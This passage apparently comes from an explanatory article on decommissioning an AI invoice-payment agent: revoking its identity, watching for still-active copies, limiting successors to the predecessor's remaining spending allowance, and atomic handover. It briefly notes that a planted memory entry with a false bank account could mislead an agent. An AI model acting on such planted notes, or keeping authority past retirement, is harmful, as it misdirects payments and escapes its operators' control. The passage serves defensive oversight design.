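The bank needs that proof less if it refuses the old identity, and it can test that refusal. Watching for later use of the identity then helps find copies that are still active. A forgotten job that runs once a year has about a one in four chance of appearing during a 90-day watch, so the company should keep the alarm for at least the longest gap between the agent's scheduled runs. The alarm costs little, so the company could keep it permanently.

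### What a replacement may inherit

It would be convenient to give the new invoice agent the old one's name, because every service already recognises it. But the bank must refuse the old agent while accepting the new one, and a shared name makes this harder. A leftover token might work again, and investigators could confuse the two agents' payments. A new name with a signed link to the predecessor avoids both problems. (An update to an agent that stays in service is different, and a new version number is enough.)

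Permissions can pass to the replacement, but copying them may increase the total the agents are allowed to do. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits the full limit, together they can spend 200. Under the paper's rules, successors receive only what the predecessor has left. If the invoice agent has spent 32,000 euros of its 50,000-euro daily limit by noon, its replacement may spend 18,000 that afternoon. With a fresh limit, the two could spend 82,000 euros in one day.

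The handover also has to disable the old agent and activate the new one in a single step. If the company activates the new one first and its system crashes before disabling the old one, both can pay invoices. Disabling the old one first is safer, but a crash would then leave the company with no agent. Zhu and Wang's program correctly handled simulated crashes at 16 points. Its guarantees hold only if every payment passes through a service that checks the current record of authority. The prototype doesn't authenticate its callers, so a bank would have to add that.

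Companies may also want to bring the old agent back if its replacement fails. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* advises archiving the old agent's prompts and other materials so that the company can restore it quickly. Archiving is compatible with retirement if the archive contains no working credentials and the restored agent registers as a new one. Zhu and Wang require the new registration even when the restored software is identical to the original, so that it can't regain a revoked permission or a limit it has already used up.

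The old agent's memory needs to be reviewed before the replacement receives it, because a planted note with a false bank account would mislead the new agent as easily as the old one.

The behavioural record is the hardest to transfer. A replacement with a different model needs new tests, however good the old agent's record was. The old record is still some evidence about the parts that stay the same, such as the payment proxy and the list of approved accounts. The bank should also keep the old agent's failures on the company's record, so that the company can't erase a bad history by retiring the agent and registering another.
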